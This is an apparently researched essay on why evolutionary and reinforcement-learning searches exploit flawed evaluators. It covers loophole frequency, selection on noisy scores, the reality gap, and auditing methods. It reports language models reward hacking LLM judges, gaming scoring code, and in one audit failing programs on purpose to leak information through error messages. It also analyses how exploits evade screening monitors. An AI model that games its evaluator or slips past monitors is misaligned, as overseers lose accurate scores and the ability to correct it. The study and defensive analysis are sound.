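Some strategies evolve often, partly because a large share of genotypes produce them. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) evolved controllers for eight small two-wheeled robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. The robots broadcast their genes by infrared to others nearby. The more often a robot reached the lamp, the more it broadcast and the fewer genes it accepted from others, so successful genes spread without a central computer.

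The textbook way to reach a lamp, which Valentino Braitenberg described, is to keep turning towards the brighter side. The robots could do this with a very simple controller. Its input was 1 if the left light sensor was brighter than the right and 0 otherwise, and four evolved whole numbers between −8 and 7 set the wheel speeds:

left wheel = a × input + b

right wheel = c × input + d

In many runs the robots evolved to loop instead. A looping robot always turns in the same direction but tightens or widens its curve depending on the light, so its loops take it to the lamp.

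There are only 16⁴ = 65,536 possible controllers. A robot turns toward its slower wheel.

| Behaviour | Controllers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the same way whichever side is brighter | 45,800 | 69.9% |
| Turns towards the brighter side | 6,580 | 10.0% |
| Turns away from the brighter side | 6,580 | 10.0% |
| Does not turn for at least one input | 6,576 | 10.0% |

These figures are upper limits for strategies that work, since some controllers in the first row just drive in a fixed circle. Even so, the count fits Lehman and colleagues' explanation that spinning fills an extremely large part of the genetic space, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part.

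In 2002, Watson and colleagues more cautiously offered this as one of several hypotheses. Looping also worked at higher motor speeds, while the hand-designed robots had to drive more slowly because they checked their light sensors too rarely and would otherwise overshoot. Looping may also have coped better with walls, other robots and differences in hardware. The evolved robots reached the lamp somewhat more often than the hand-designed ones, so looping was a valid though unexpected solution, and selection might have favoured it even if it had been rare.

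The starting point could also have mattered, because every weight began at zero and each mutation changed a weight by at most one. One mutation can make such a robot circle, but it takes at least three to make it turn towards the light whether it is on the left or the right.

Simple strategies tend to fill more of the space because they place fewer demands on the genotype. If a strategy works whenever *k* particular bits have the right values, all the other bits are free to vary, and the strategy's share of the genotypes is

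2⁻ᵏ

A strategy that needs 13 particular bits occurs in about one genotype in 8,000, and one that needs 20 occurs in about one in a million. In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued that many maps like the one from genotype to strategy strongly favour simple outputs. This is a problem for designers because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task. Sims's falling creatures are an example.

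Suppose an experimenter tests 250,000 candidates, about as many as Thompson did. Each is an independent random draw, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being the intended solution. The experimenter should expect about 25 exploits. The chance of finding the intended solution at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^250,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22

In nearly four out of five such experiments, therefore, the intended solution never appears and has no chance to compete.

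In a real evolutionary run, candidates aren't independent, because children resemble their parents. One successful exploit can soon have hundreds of descendants. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in language-model-guided evolution. In one task, programs had to schedule 300 transactions, and the best evolved program scored about five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at the exploit's level.

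The researchers also had the same model write thousands of independent programs without selection. Evolution used about six times as many tokens per program, so they compared the two using equal numbers of tokens. With the exploits removed, evolution was at most 5 per cent better in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, so independent draws were a fair approximation for most of these tasks. The three exceptions all came from the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. Evolution did 23 to 28 per cent better on that problem because, according to Oved and colleagues, editing a good program kept improving the results.

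### Whether small steps lead to it

A strategy can be extremely rare among genotypes and still evolve easily if each small step towards it raises the score. Thompson's tone discriminator therefore needed a score that reflected small changes in voltage.

In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested the importance of such steps in Avida (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*). They wanted to see whether its digital organisms could evolve EQU, a logical operation that compares two 32-bit numbers and gives a 1 wherever their bits match. EQU was the hardest of the nine operations that earned extra processor time. Their shortest handwritten program for it had 19 instructions, and no single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the easiest operation.

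| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No single simpler operation was essential, but EQU never evolved when none of them was rewarded. The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genotypes on average than the others, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. They failed because selection did not preserve the simpler operations from which EQU evolved in the other populations.

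Selection can also reach exploits such as falling over through small, rewarded steps, because each extra centimetre of height slightly increased the fitness of Sims's creatures. The exponential reward for logical operations was designed to provide such steps, but a designer who rewards distance may accidentally create steps towards the wrong strategy.

Evolution can also proceed through neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged but alter which genotypes further mutations can reach. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, illustrate this with a genotype of two bits that scores 1 only if both bits are 1. From 00, no single mutation improves the score. A mutation to 01 leaves the score unchanged, but 11 is then one mutation away.

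In a large search space, chains of neutral mutations can extend very far. Each of Thompson's 1,800-bit genotypes has 1,800 neighbours that differ by a single bit, so a population that looks stuck may have many ways to drift. Picturing the space as hills in three dimensions therefore makes a population seem more likely to get trapped on a local peak than it is.

Populations sometimes cross a valley, where the next step lowers the score. Lenski and colleagues reconstructed the 111 mutational steps that led to EQU in one population, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. Step 110 destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost the ability, so the harmful mutation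 had been necessary.

Lehman and colleagues write that two mutations of this severity helped EQU evolve, but the original study supports this for only one of them. The other damaged the organism's ability to copy itself, and the next mutation repaired the damage. Of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, five had a harmful mutation immediately before it, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

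Any one lineage in this experiment was unlikely to cross a valley, because each copy had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of replacing one given instruction with another given instruction, and a lineage with half the normal fitness soon dies out. But when 3,600 organisms copy themselves for thousands of generations, there are many chances for a crossing. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared such populations with others in which the researchers disallowed harmful mutations. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness, because some harmful mutations led across valleys that were otherwise impassable.

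A landscape is deceptive when following the score leads away from the best solution. Suppose a genotype has five bits and scores one point for each 1, except that 00000 scores six. Of the 32 genotypes, 26 have at least two 1s. From any of these, every mutation that raises the score adds another 1, so selection ends at 11111 with a score of five. If 11111 is an exploit and 00000 is the intended solution, selection from these 26 genotypes leads to the exploit even though it scores less.

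Novelty search is meant to avoid this by ignoring the score. Kenneth Stanley had the idea while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing which ones become parents. He was breeding variations on an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. A few selections later he had a picture of a car. If he had been aiming for a car from the start, he would have had no reason to choose an alien face.

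Stanley and Joel Lehman turned this into an algorithm that selects whatever behaves most differently from what the search has already found. A usual measure of novelty is

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where the d's are the distances from candidate x's behaviour to the *k* most similar behaviours on record. In the parcel example, the behaviour could be the place where a robot ends up.

Novelty search selects candidates for new behaviour and ignores the score, so a misleading score doesn't affect it. It can still select exploits of the simulator, because a robot flung across the room by a simulator fault also ends up somewhere new. MAP-Elites also preserves variety, but it uses the score to choose between candidates that behave alike.

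### Strategies that survive mutation

A candidate's descendants also have to score well, and mutation will have altered many of them. Selection can therefore favour genotypes that mutation rarely damages, even if the fitness function does not measure robustness to mutation.

Researchers in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, encountered a form of this called bloat. Their programs kept growing until testing them made the algorithm very slow. The researchers could delete much of the code without changing what the programs did.

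Useless code protects the rest of the program by taking some of the random changes. Suppose a program has 20 instructions that matter, and each child receives one random change. Without useless code, every change hits an instruction that matters. With 80 useless instructions added, only a fifth of changes do. This works only if the number of changes per child is fixed. If each instruction has its own fixed chance of changing, extra code doesn't protect the important ones.

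Bloat also slows improvement, because fewer mutations have any effect. Lehman and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which experimenters let the mutation rate evolve, expecting better results, but the populations evolved to stop mutating altogether. This helped in the short term because most mutations are harmful, but it left no new variation for selection to act on.

The "survival of the flattest" experiments in Avida showed the same pressure at work on replication. A simple formula shows when robustness outweighs speed. If an organism makes copies at rate *r*, *c* of its instructions are essential, and each has a chance *u* of mutating, its rate of producing undamaged copies is

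r × (1 − u)ᶜ

In this invented example, the fast organism has r = 1.5 and c = 40, and the robust one has r = 1 and c = 15.

| Mutation rate per instruction | Fast organism | Robust organism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| 1.6% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3.0% | 0.44 | 0.63 |

According to *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), the faster organism in 12 of the experiment's 40 pairs replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its robust counterpart, but lost to it in all 12 pairs once the mutation rate was high enough. Wilke and Adami (2003) write that selection for robustness can be stronger than selection for replication rate, so that a population's average fitness rises while individuals replicate more slowly.

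This can also happen with an ordinary fitness function. Thompson and colleagues report that even when the whole population starts on an isolated peak, it can abandon that peak for a lower, smoother one. An exploit that still works after most mutations could therefore displace an intended solution that scores higher but breaks easily. The effect should be weaker in algorithms that copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, because the population then can't lose its best solution to mutation.

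### Selecting the highest scores

Even if exploits were no commoner or easier to reach than good solutions, choosing the highest scores would favour candidates that the score overrates. Suppose each score S is the sum of the candidate's true value V and an error E:

S = V + E

Let V and E be independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σV² and σE². Among candidates with the same score s, the error must be s − v if the true value is v, so the probability density of v is proportional to

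exp[−v²/(2σV²) − (s − v)²/(2σE²)]

This is another normal distribution, and its mean is the value of v at which the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−v/σV² + (s − v)/σE² = 0

and solving for v gives

E[V | S = s] = s × σV² / (σV² + σE²)

The expected true value is a fixed fraction of the score, and the rest is error.

For example, suppose the true value has a standard deviation of 3 points and the error has one of 4. The fraction is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, and the scores have a standard deviation of √25 = 5. Among 250,000 independent candidates, the highest score will typically be about 4.6 standard deviations, or 23 points, above average. The expected true value of that candidate is 0.36 × 23, or about 8.3 points above average, and the other 14.7 points are error. The candidate with the highest true value would typically be about 13.8 points above average.

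When errors are normally distributed, stronger selection still helps. A score of 30 predicts a higher true value than a score of 20, though the expected difference is less than ten points. This no longer holds if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more likely than under a normal distribution.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 also triggers a fault that adds 100 points to its score, regardless of the candidate's true value. About 25 of the 250,000 candidates will trigger the fault, and they will rank highest.

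| Score | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 |
| 23 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 3.6 |

The winner will probably score about 110, but its expected true value is only 3.6. Choosing the top candidate worked better before the fault existed. If the size of the error follows a power law instead of being fixed, the expected true value falls towards zero as the score rises, because a huge error becomes by far the most likely explanation for a huge score.

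The exploit in Oved's scheduling task looks like this kind of error. One evolutionary method appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06, but this fell to 1.02 when the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction.

Testing a candidate repeatedly averages out random errors in its score, but a fault in the evaluator produces the same error every time. Offspring also inherit strategies that exploit the fault, but not lucky scores. Selection therefore accumulates these repeatable errors over many generations.

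### Evolution compared with gradient-based learning

Gradient-based learning calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the objective, then adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves it. This requires an objective with a useful slope. If a score jumps to its maximum when a number overflows or a file disappears, no slope leads up to the jump. Evolution needs only the score, so it can exploit such faults once a mutation triggers them.

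Reinforcement learning also needs only a score from its evaluator, though it commonly uses gradients to update the agent. Many of the exploits that Dharna and colleagues collected came from agents trained this way, so using a non-differentiable evaluator does little to prevent exploits.

Reinforcement learning varies an agent's actions, whereas evolution strategies, the family that includes the *Q\*bert* algorithm, vary its parameters. In their standard form they do not maximise the score f(θ) of a single set of parameters θ. They maximise the average score of randomly altered copies:

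J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

where ε is normally distributed noise and σ sets its size. The slope of this smoothed objective is

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) × E[f(θ + σε) × ε]

The algorithm estimates it by multiplying each copy's noise by that copy's score and averaging the results. The algorithm therefore moves towards the alterations that scored well, without needing the slope of f itself. The *Q\*bert* algorithm used ranks instead of raw scores, so it follows this formula only loosely.

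Smoothing lowers narrow peaks more than broad ones. Suppose there is a single parameter and a peak has the shape of a normal curve, with height *h* and width *a*. After smoothing, its height is

h × a / √(a² + σ²)

An exploit might have a height of 10 and a width of 0.1, while an intended solution has a height of 5 and a width of 2.

| Size of the noise, σ | Smoothed height of the exploit | Smoothed height of the intended solution |
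|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

With enough noise in the parameters, selection stops favouring an exploit that requires exact values. But if the exploit works across a wider range of values than the intended solution, this smoothing favours it even more. Noise in the evaluation can also smooth the fitness landscape. Thompson and colleagues write that it blurs rugged regions into rolling hills, which are easier to climb.

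Recent work on language models gives some support to the idea that averaging over altered copies reduces exploits. In 2025 Xin Qiu, Risto Miikkulainen and colleagues used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the parameters of models with billions of parameters. They reported less reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a reward, than with reinforcement learning. They suggested that a distribution of altered models is harder to push into an exploit than a single model. The result is encouraging for this kind of evolution, but it is little evidence about algorithms that keep individual high scorers, such as GenProg or AlphaEvolve. Evolution as a whole doesn't seem to exploit more or less than gradient-based learning. Which of them exploits more in a given case depends on whether the reward rises gradually towards the exploit, how precisely the parameters must be set to reach it, and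 whether the algorithm averages over altered copies.

### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

If exploits arise from how often a strategy appears and how well it scores, a designer should be able to predict them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) did this for reinforcement learning. It trained a small language model to answer mathematics problems and used another language model to judge the answers. Such judges sometimes accept absurd answers, including a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:".

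Before training, the researchers measured two things for each of 14 kinds of absurd answer: how often the model produced it, and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two to get what they call its exposure. The model gave 256 answers per training step, so the expected number of rewarded answers of each kind was

256 × (chance of producing it) × (chance that the judge accepts it)

For example, an answer that the model gives 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 30 per cent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the model gives 1 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time earns about 2.3. The model should therefore exploit the first answer sooner, even though the second is three times as likely to fool the judge.

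The model learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit it learned had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the answer the judge accepted most often in only six. In five runs, the first exploit ranked top on neither measure alone. When the researchers blocked one kind of answer and recorded a new prediction before training, the prediction was right in three of four runs.

The difficulty of the problems mattered as well. Every exploit arose on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, and the weight of a rewarded answer is

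√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the proportion of answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 20 per cent, as it roughly did on hard problems, the weight is about 1.9. At 64 per cent, typical of easy problems, it is about 0.7. When honest attempts usually fail, a successful exploit stands out more.

The original model gave only 19 absurd answers in 174,760 responses, too few to study, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. In the main runs, about a quarter of the examples were absurd answers. The researchers then repeated the test with only two kinds of absurd answer, which made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, and correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. The study covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models might find tricks that are not on the list of 14.

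A designer could adapt Lyu and colleagues' check to evolution, which they did not study, by scoring a large sample of random genotypes and their mutants before the search. It would work best for exploits that are common from the start. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several of their runs, an exploit that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first. Evolution could depart further from the prediction, because the judge gives every accepted answer the same reward, while a fitness function may give one exploit five times the score of anything else. Such an exploit can take over after appearing only once. The check would also miss strategies like EQU, which no sample of early genotypes would contain.

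## How examining behaviour reveals what scores hide

Researchers can't find strategies that evolve late in a run by checking before it starts, so they also have to examine the evolved candidates. In most well-documented cases, they looked because something about the result was odd.

| Case | Warning sign | Check that exposed the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Krčah's jumping creatures | Jumps improved nearly tenfold | Watching them |
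| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Nearly perfect controllers almost at once | Checking the simulator |
| OSCAR-6 robot arm | Evolution took five times as long | Watching the arm |
| Hodjat's multiplexer | Too few rules for the job | Testing every possible input |
| Thompson's tone discriminator | Timing without a clock | Clamping cells and tracing ancestors |
| Layzell's radio | Weak, unsteady output | Oscilloscope, and a hand near the circuit |
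| Ofria's organisms | Replication rates rose despite a rule against it | Comparing the test's inputs with the population's |
| GenProg's 55 repairs | None in the published totals | Rerunning the tests and comparing outputs |
| Memory policy | Discarding 88 per cent of tokens cost almost nothing | Listing the tokens it kept |
| Transaction scheduler | Five times the baseline score | Counting the transactions it scheduled |

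The multiplexer, the robot arm and the tone discriminator all did what their designers had asked, so a warning sign justifies a closer look but does not prove an exploit. The list is also biased towards exploits that somebody noticed, and probably leaves out any that raised a score by a believable 5 per cent.

### Watching candidates and changing their surroundings

Watching a candidate takes little effort and catches anything that looks wrong to a person. It can miss a strategy that appears only in some trials. If the strategy appears in a proportion q of trials, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is

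1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The best *Q\*bert* network scored close to a million in eight of its 30 games. A viewer would have had a 27 per cent chance of seeing the blinking platforms by watching one game and a 79 per cent chance by watching five.

A behaviour archive, such as a MAP-Elites grid, gives researchers many different candidates to watch. The elbow-walking robot stood out because it filled a cell that researchers had expected to stay empty. But each cell keeps only its highest scorer, so an exploit can replace a valid solution that behaves similarly. The archive also depends on measuring behaviour correctly. In ACES, for example, the puzzles looked varied only because the labelling model had copied their comments.

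Some mechanisms have no visible effect under normal conditions. To find them, the researcher has to change the conditions and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Ofria did with his input numbers and Thompson with a light bulb. This reveals what a candidate depends on only if the researcher thinks to vary it, and few would think to vary something like a soldering iron on the next workbench.

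### Disabling parts, tracing ancestors and reading code

Disabling one part at a time shows which parts a candidate needs, but it misses parts that can replace each other, as some cells in Thompson's circuit apparently could. Disabling every pair of his 100 cells would have taken 4,950 trials. A damaged candidate may also do something new, as the robot arm did when it forced its locked gripper open with the box.

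If the algorithm stores every ancestor, a researcher can find the first one that showed a behaviour and compare it with its parent. This lineage tracing shows when the behaviour arose and which mutation produced it, but not whether it is acceptable. Thompson and Layzell learned more from this comparison than from the finished circuit's logic diagram. Lineage tracing is less informative when a language model rewrites a whole function in one step, because any part of the new code could be the cause.

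Reading an evolved program can immediately reveal how it gets its score. The memory policy's exploit, for example, depended on five missing characters. Reading helps much less with a neural network of 1.7 million parameters, or with a circuit whose behaviour depends on stray charge that no diagram includes.

Logs can contain evidence that is missing from the winning program. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which used language-model agents to evolve programs and run experiments, describes an audit of 90 runs and 13 earlier attempts. When a program failed, the evaluator sent the model the full error message. In 120 of the 131 failures in the 90 runs, that message showed where the evaluator was stored. The audit found no program that used this information and no reasoning trace that mentioned the evaluator's file.

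It did find two runs in which the model made programs fail on purpose, to send itself information through the error messages. One program tested about 150 rules on data it had generated and returned their rankings. The other returned its own internal counters. Neither returned any of the hidden test data. An audit of only the highest-scoring programs could easily have missed these two, because they had failed.

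### Tests that the search has not used

Held-back tests catch programs that have memorised the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how well this works on coding agents, which were not evolving. The agents attempted 154 programming problems and could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers held back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten.

On the 145 problems with clear requirements, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden tests, but three programs that used a shortcut instead of a general solution did. Four honest attempts failed one hidden test each, so the method would have wrongly cast suspicion on them. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Pinville, Koos and colleagues, distinguishes a robot's ability to cope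 with situations close to those used for scoring from its ability to cope with quite different ones. The usual hidden tests mostly measure the first ability.

Rerunning the evaluator is an even weaker check. In one of the tasks that Oved and colleagues studied, programs planned how to send data across a network as cheaply as possible. The simulator calculated the cost from network data the program itself submitted, so a program that altered this data could send everything to the right place at a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning the simulator gave the same false cost. The researchers caught this only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

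A second simulator can expose a fault in the first. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, used two simulators to evolve whole-body movements for Nao, a small humanoid robot. A controller that exploits a collision bug in one simulator is unlikely to find the same bug in another, but two simulators that make the same approximation can be exploited in the same way. Testing on the real robot avoids this problem but is usually too slow to repeat for every candidate, so researchers have looked for ways to evolve controllers in simulation that still work on real robots.

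### Minimal simulations

The obvious way to narrow the reality gap is to make the simulator more accurate. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, did almost the opposite. He modelled a few features of the world roughly and made everything else so unreliable that controllers had to ignore it. The method has three steps:

1. List the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, and model only those. Jakobi calls them the base set.
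2. Find everything else in the simulator that a controller could detect, and vary it at random from one trial to the next. These features, which he calls implementation aspects, have no counterpart in reality.
3. Vary the base set slightly between trials too, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model.

Adding the same noise to every trial is not enough, because controllers can evolve to rely on noise that is always present. In earlier experiments, reported in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested different amounts of noise in a simulation of Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. When the simulator was noisier than reality, controllers evolved that used the extra noise, and they failed badly on the real robot.

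Jakobi first tried the full method on a T-shaped maze. The Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on its left or right, and at the junction had to turn towards the side where the lamp had been. The score for a trial was the distance travelled plus 100 points for the correct turn, and fitness was the average score over ten trials.

A controller that always turns left earns the 100 points in about half its trials, so it usually scores lower than one that remembers the lamp. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten trials right by luck. A typical run produced about 100,000 offspring, so if all of them had guessed, around 100 would have had a perfect first result. Jakobi's algorithm scored both parents again whenever they reproduced, so a lucky score was unlikely to last. Ofria's first tests lacked this protection.

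Jakobi's simulator represented the T-shaped maze as two separate straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program turned it through 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second. A real robot at the junction has an opening behind it, but the simulated one had a wall. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall meaningless by setting them high in some trials and low or random in others. He also varied the starting angle, the corridor's length, and its width, which ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres.

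The simulator took about 300 lines of code and could run the equivalent of 17 months of robot time in about four hours. Jakobi then loaded one evolved network onto a real Khepera and ran 60 trials, and the robot turned the right way in all of them. Twenty of the trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In his second, harder task, a robot with a camera had to find a white triangle on a black wall and drive to it, ignoring a white square, while lamps overhead flashed at different rates. The simulator gave each pixel a brightness from 0 to 15. Pixels showing bare wall were between 0 and 13, those showing a shape were 14 or 15, and those showing the floor or ceiling could have any value. The way the values changed within these ranges varied between trials.

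The evolved network reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. One of the five failures happened when Jakobi blocked the light while polishing the rails. Earlier controllers, evolved on the real robot, had succeeded about 80 per cent of the time in steady light but failed completely under the flashing lamps.

This comparison makes the simulator look slightly better than it was, because Jakobi also changed the type of network. The original type never evolved to perform reliably in his simulation. Each set of trials tested only one network, so the results are strong evidence about those two controllers but weaker evidence about the method.

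Jakobi says that the hardest part is finding the implementation aspects. If the designer misses one, evolution can still use it. With too much variation, however, no reliable controller evolves. A quarter of a century later, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) wrote in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* that the field still lacked methods for choosing suitable ranges. Jakobi's approach also rules out circuits like Thompson's, whose success depended on physics that nobody had listed.

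### The transferability approach

Jakobi used the real robot only at the end. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux instead used a few real trials during evolution to learn where the simulator goes wrong. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a transferability function, which takes a description of a solution and estimates how well the simulation matches reality for it. Calculating this exactly would require a real trial of every candidate, so the algorithm learns an approximation:

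1. Evolve controllers in simulation and record how each one behaves.
2. From time to time, run one of them on the real robot, preferably one that behaves differently from those already tested.
3. Measure the difference between its simulated and real behaviour.
4. Use these measurements to predict the difference for controllers that have not had a real trial.
5. Select for a high simulated score and a small predicted difference, then repeat.

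Selection on two measures works by dominance. If f is the simulated score and d is the predicted difference, controller a dominates controller b when

f(a) ≥ f(b) and d(a) ≤ d(b)

and a is strictly better on at least one of the two. The algorithm favours controllers that no other controller dominates. For the parcel robot, with invented figures, it might have these four:

| Controller | Simulated distance (metres) | Predicted difference (metres) | Dominated? |
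|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 40 steps per second | 9.0 | 8.0 | No |
| Walks backwards | 7.0 | 0.5 | No |
| Hops | 6.0 | 2.0 | Yes, by the backwards walker |
| Shuffles | 4.0 | 0.3 | No |

The fast stepper survives because no other candidate matches its score, but the designer can see that most of its 9 metres come from an error and choose the backwards walker instead.

Koos and his colleagues tried the approach on a wheeled robot that had to navigate a maze and on a four-legged walking robot. They found controllers that worked in reality after about ten trials on each physical robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) applied the approach to a collection of walking gaits evolved in one run, which needed a few dozen short tests on the robot. With so few real trials, the accuracy of the predictions depends on how similar the errors are among controllers with similar descriptions.

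Neither this approach nor Jakobi's corrects a badly chosen fitness function. The parcel robot that topples and rolls would roll just as well on a real floor. With a score of 9 metres and a predicted difference of, say, 0.2, it would dominate every controller in the table.

### A second agent that screens candidates

Language-model-guided evolution can produce hundreds of programs in a run, too many for most people to read. In Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), a coding agent writes each program and an evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the second agent flags a program as an exploit, Vesper does not use it as a parent.

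The researchers tested Vesper on a standard problem: placing 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Each run could use up to 40 million tokens, and every condition was run twice. Either GPT-5.2-Codex or the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote the programs, and the smaller model always did the screening. In some runs the agents could also consult a database of past attempts.

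| Model writing the programs | Past attempts available | Average programs per run | Flagged | Best score with screening | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

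Without screening, the stronger model's top raw score was over 10 billion, so for the last column the researchers discarded every score above 3 after the run ended. They write that screening improved the stronger model's results, but their table shows no benefit over this cap. Screening also left fewer tokens for writing programs. With only two runs per condition, the differences in the best scores could easily be due to chance.

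The cap has a mathematical justification. The circles' areas can't add up to more than the area of the square, so π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1. The square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares, which gives

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Any higher score must be false. A false score of 2.7 would still get through, but an evaluator can catch it by confirming that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. Oved and colleagues used an evaluator that validated the output on the same kind of problem, and they report no winning exploits on it.

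Nobody checked by hand which of Vesper's programs were exploits, so the screening agent's detection rate is unknown. The agent flagged none of the about 376 programs that the smaller model wrote in its four screened runs, which suggests that it rarely raises false alarms. A detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged around 19 of them. The agent may make more mistakes with the stronger model's programs, which could be harder to understand.

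Gabor and colleagues checked their language-model judges against human reviewers. The GPT-5 judge flagged 12 of 308 submissions, and the reviewers disagreed with three of these. It missed two known cases, both on problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. On such problems, it is often debatable what counts as cheating. The reviewers looked mainly at submissions that some automated method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would probably not appear in these figures.

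*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examines why such judges fail. Judges that caught an exploit usually quoted the exact lines responsible, and comparing the behaviour with a legitimate alternative helped. Judges that missed one often trusted the user's approval in the transcript or dismissed a degenerate program as poor engineering. The judges unanimously but wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of the honest transcripts, though an individual judge's false-alarm rate could be much higher.

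### Where to audit

Researchers can choose how often a detector raises false alarms. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes judges that score suspicion from 0 to 10. The researchers set a threshold for each judge on each task so that the judge would wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest attempts.

Whether a 5 per cent rate is tolerable depends on how common exploits are. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of exploits and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest candidates. If a proportion p of the candidates are exploits, the proportion of flags that are right is

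0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

In a search with 10,000 candidates, of which 1 per cent are exploits, the detector flags 90 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate candidates. Only 90 of the 585 flagged candidates, about 15 per cent, are exploits.

Now suppose that 50 of the exploits are among the 100 highest scorers. If the researcher audits only those 100, the detector flags 45 exploits and wrongly flags two or three other candidates, so about 95 per cent of its flags are correct.

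| Share of candidates that are exploits | Flags that are right | Unflagged candidates that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The last column is less encouraging. Nearly all the top scorers that the detector flags are exploits, but so are almost one in ten of those it passes. A designer who plans to use the winner should therefore examine it by other methods, even if the detector has passed it.

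Oved and colleagues chose which programs to audit in a similar way. They went through each run in order and reran a program only if its score would have beaten the best one verified so far, which took about six reruns per run instead of 200. Because they did this after the runs had finished, they had to leave out three runs in which all the top programs in the records were exploits. They recommend recording the necessary measurement during the search. For the scheduler, that would be one extra number per program, the count of transactions it scheduled.

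### When selection acts on the audit

Vesper's screening happens during the search, which stops known exploits from spreading. It also makes the screening agent part of the evaluator, because a program has to pass the agent's check to leave descendants. Ofria's test became part of selection in the same way.

A detector can get worse without changing, because the exploits it misses are the ones that reproduce. Suppose an exploit comes in two versions with equal scores, and the detector catches version A 95 per cent of the time but version B only 40 per cent of the time. At first, 90 per cent of the exploits are version A, so the detector catches about 90 per cent overall. The survivors then produce exact copies of themselves, which the detector screens in turn.

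| Round of screening | Share of exploits that are version B | Exploits caught |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% |
| Second | 57% | 64% |
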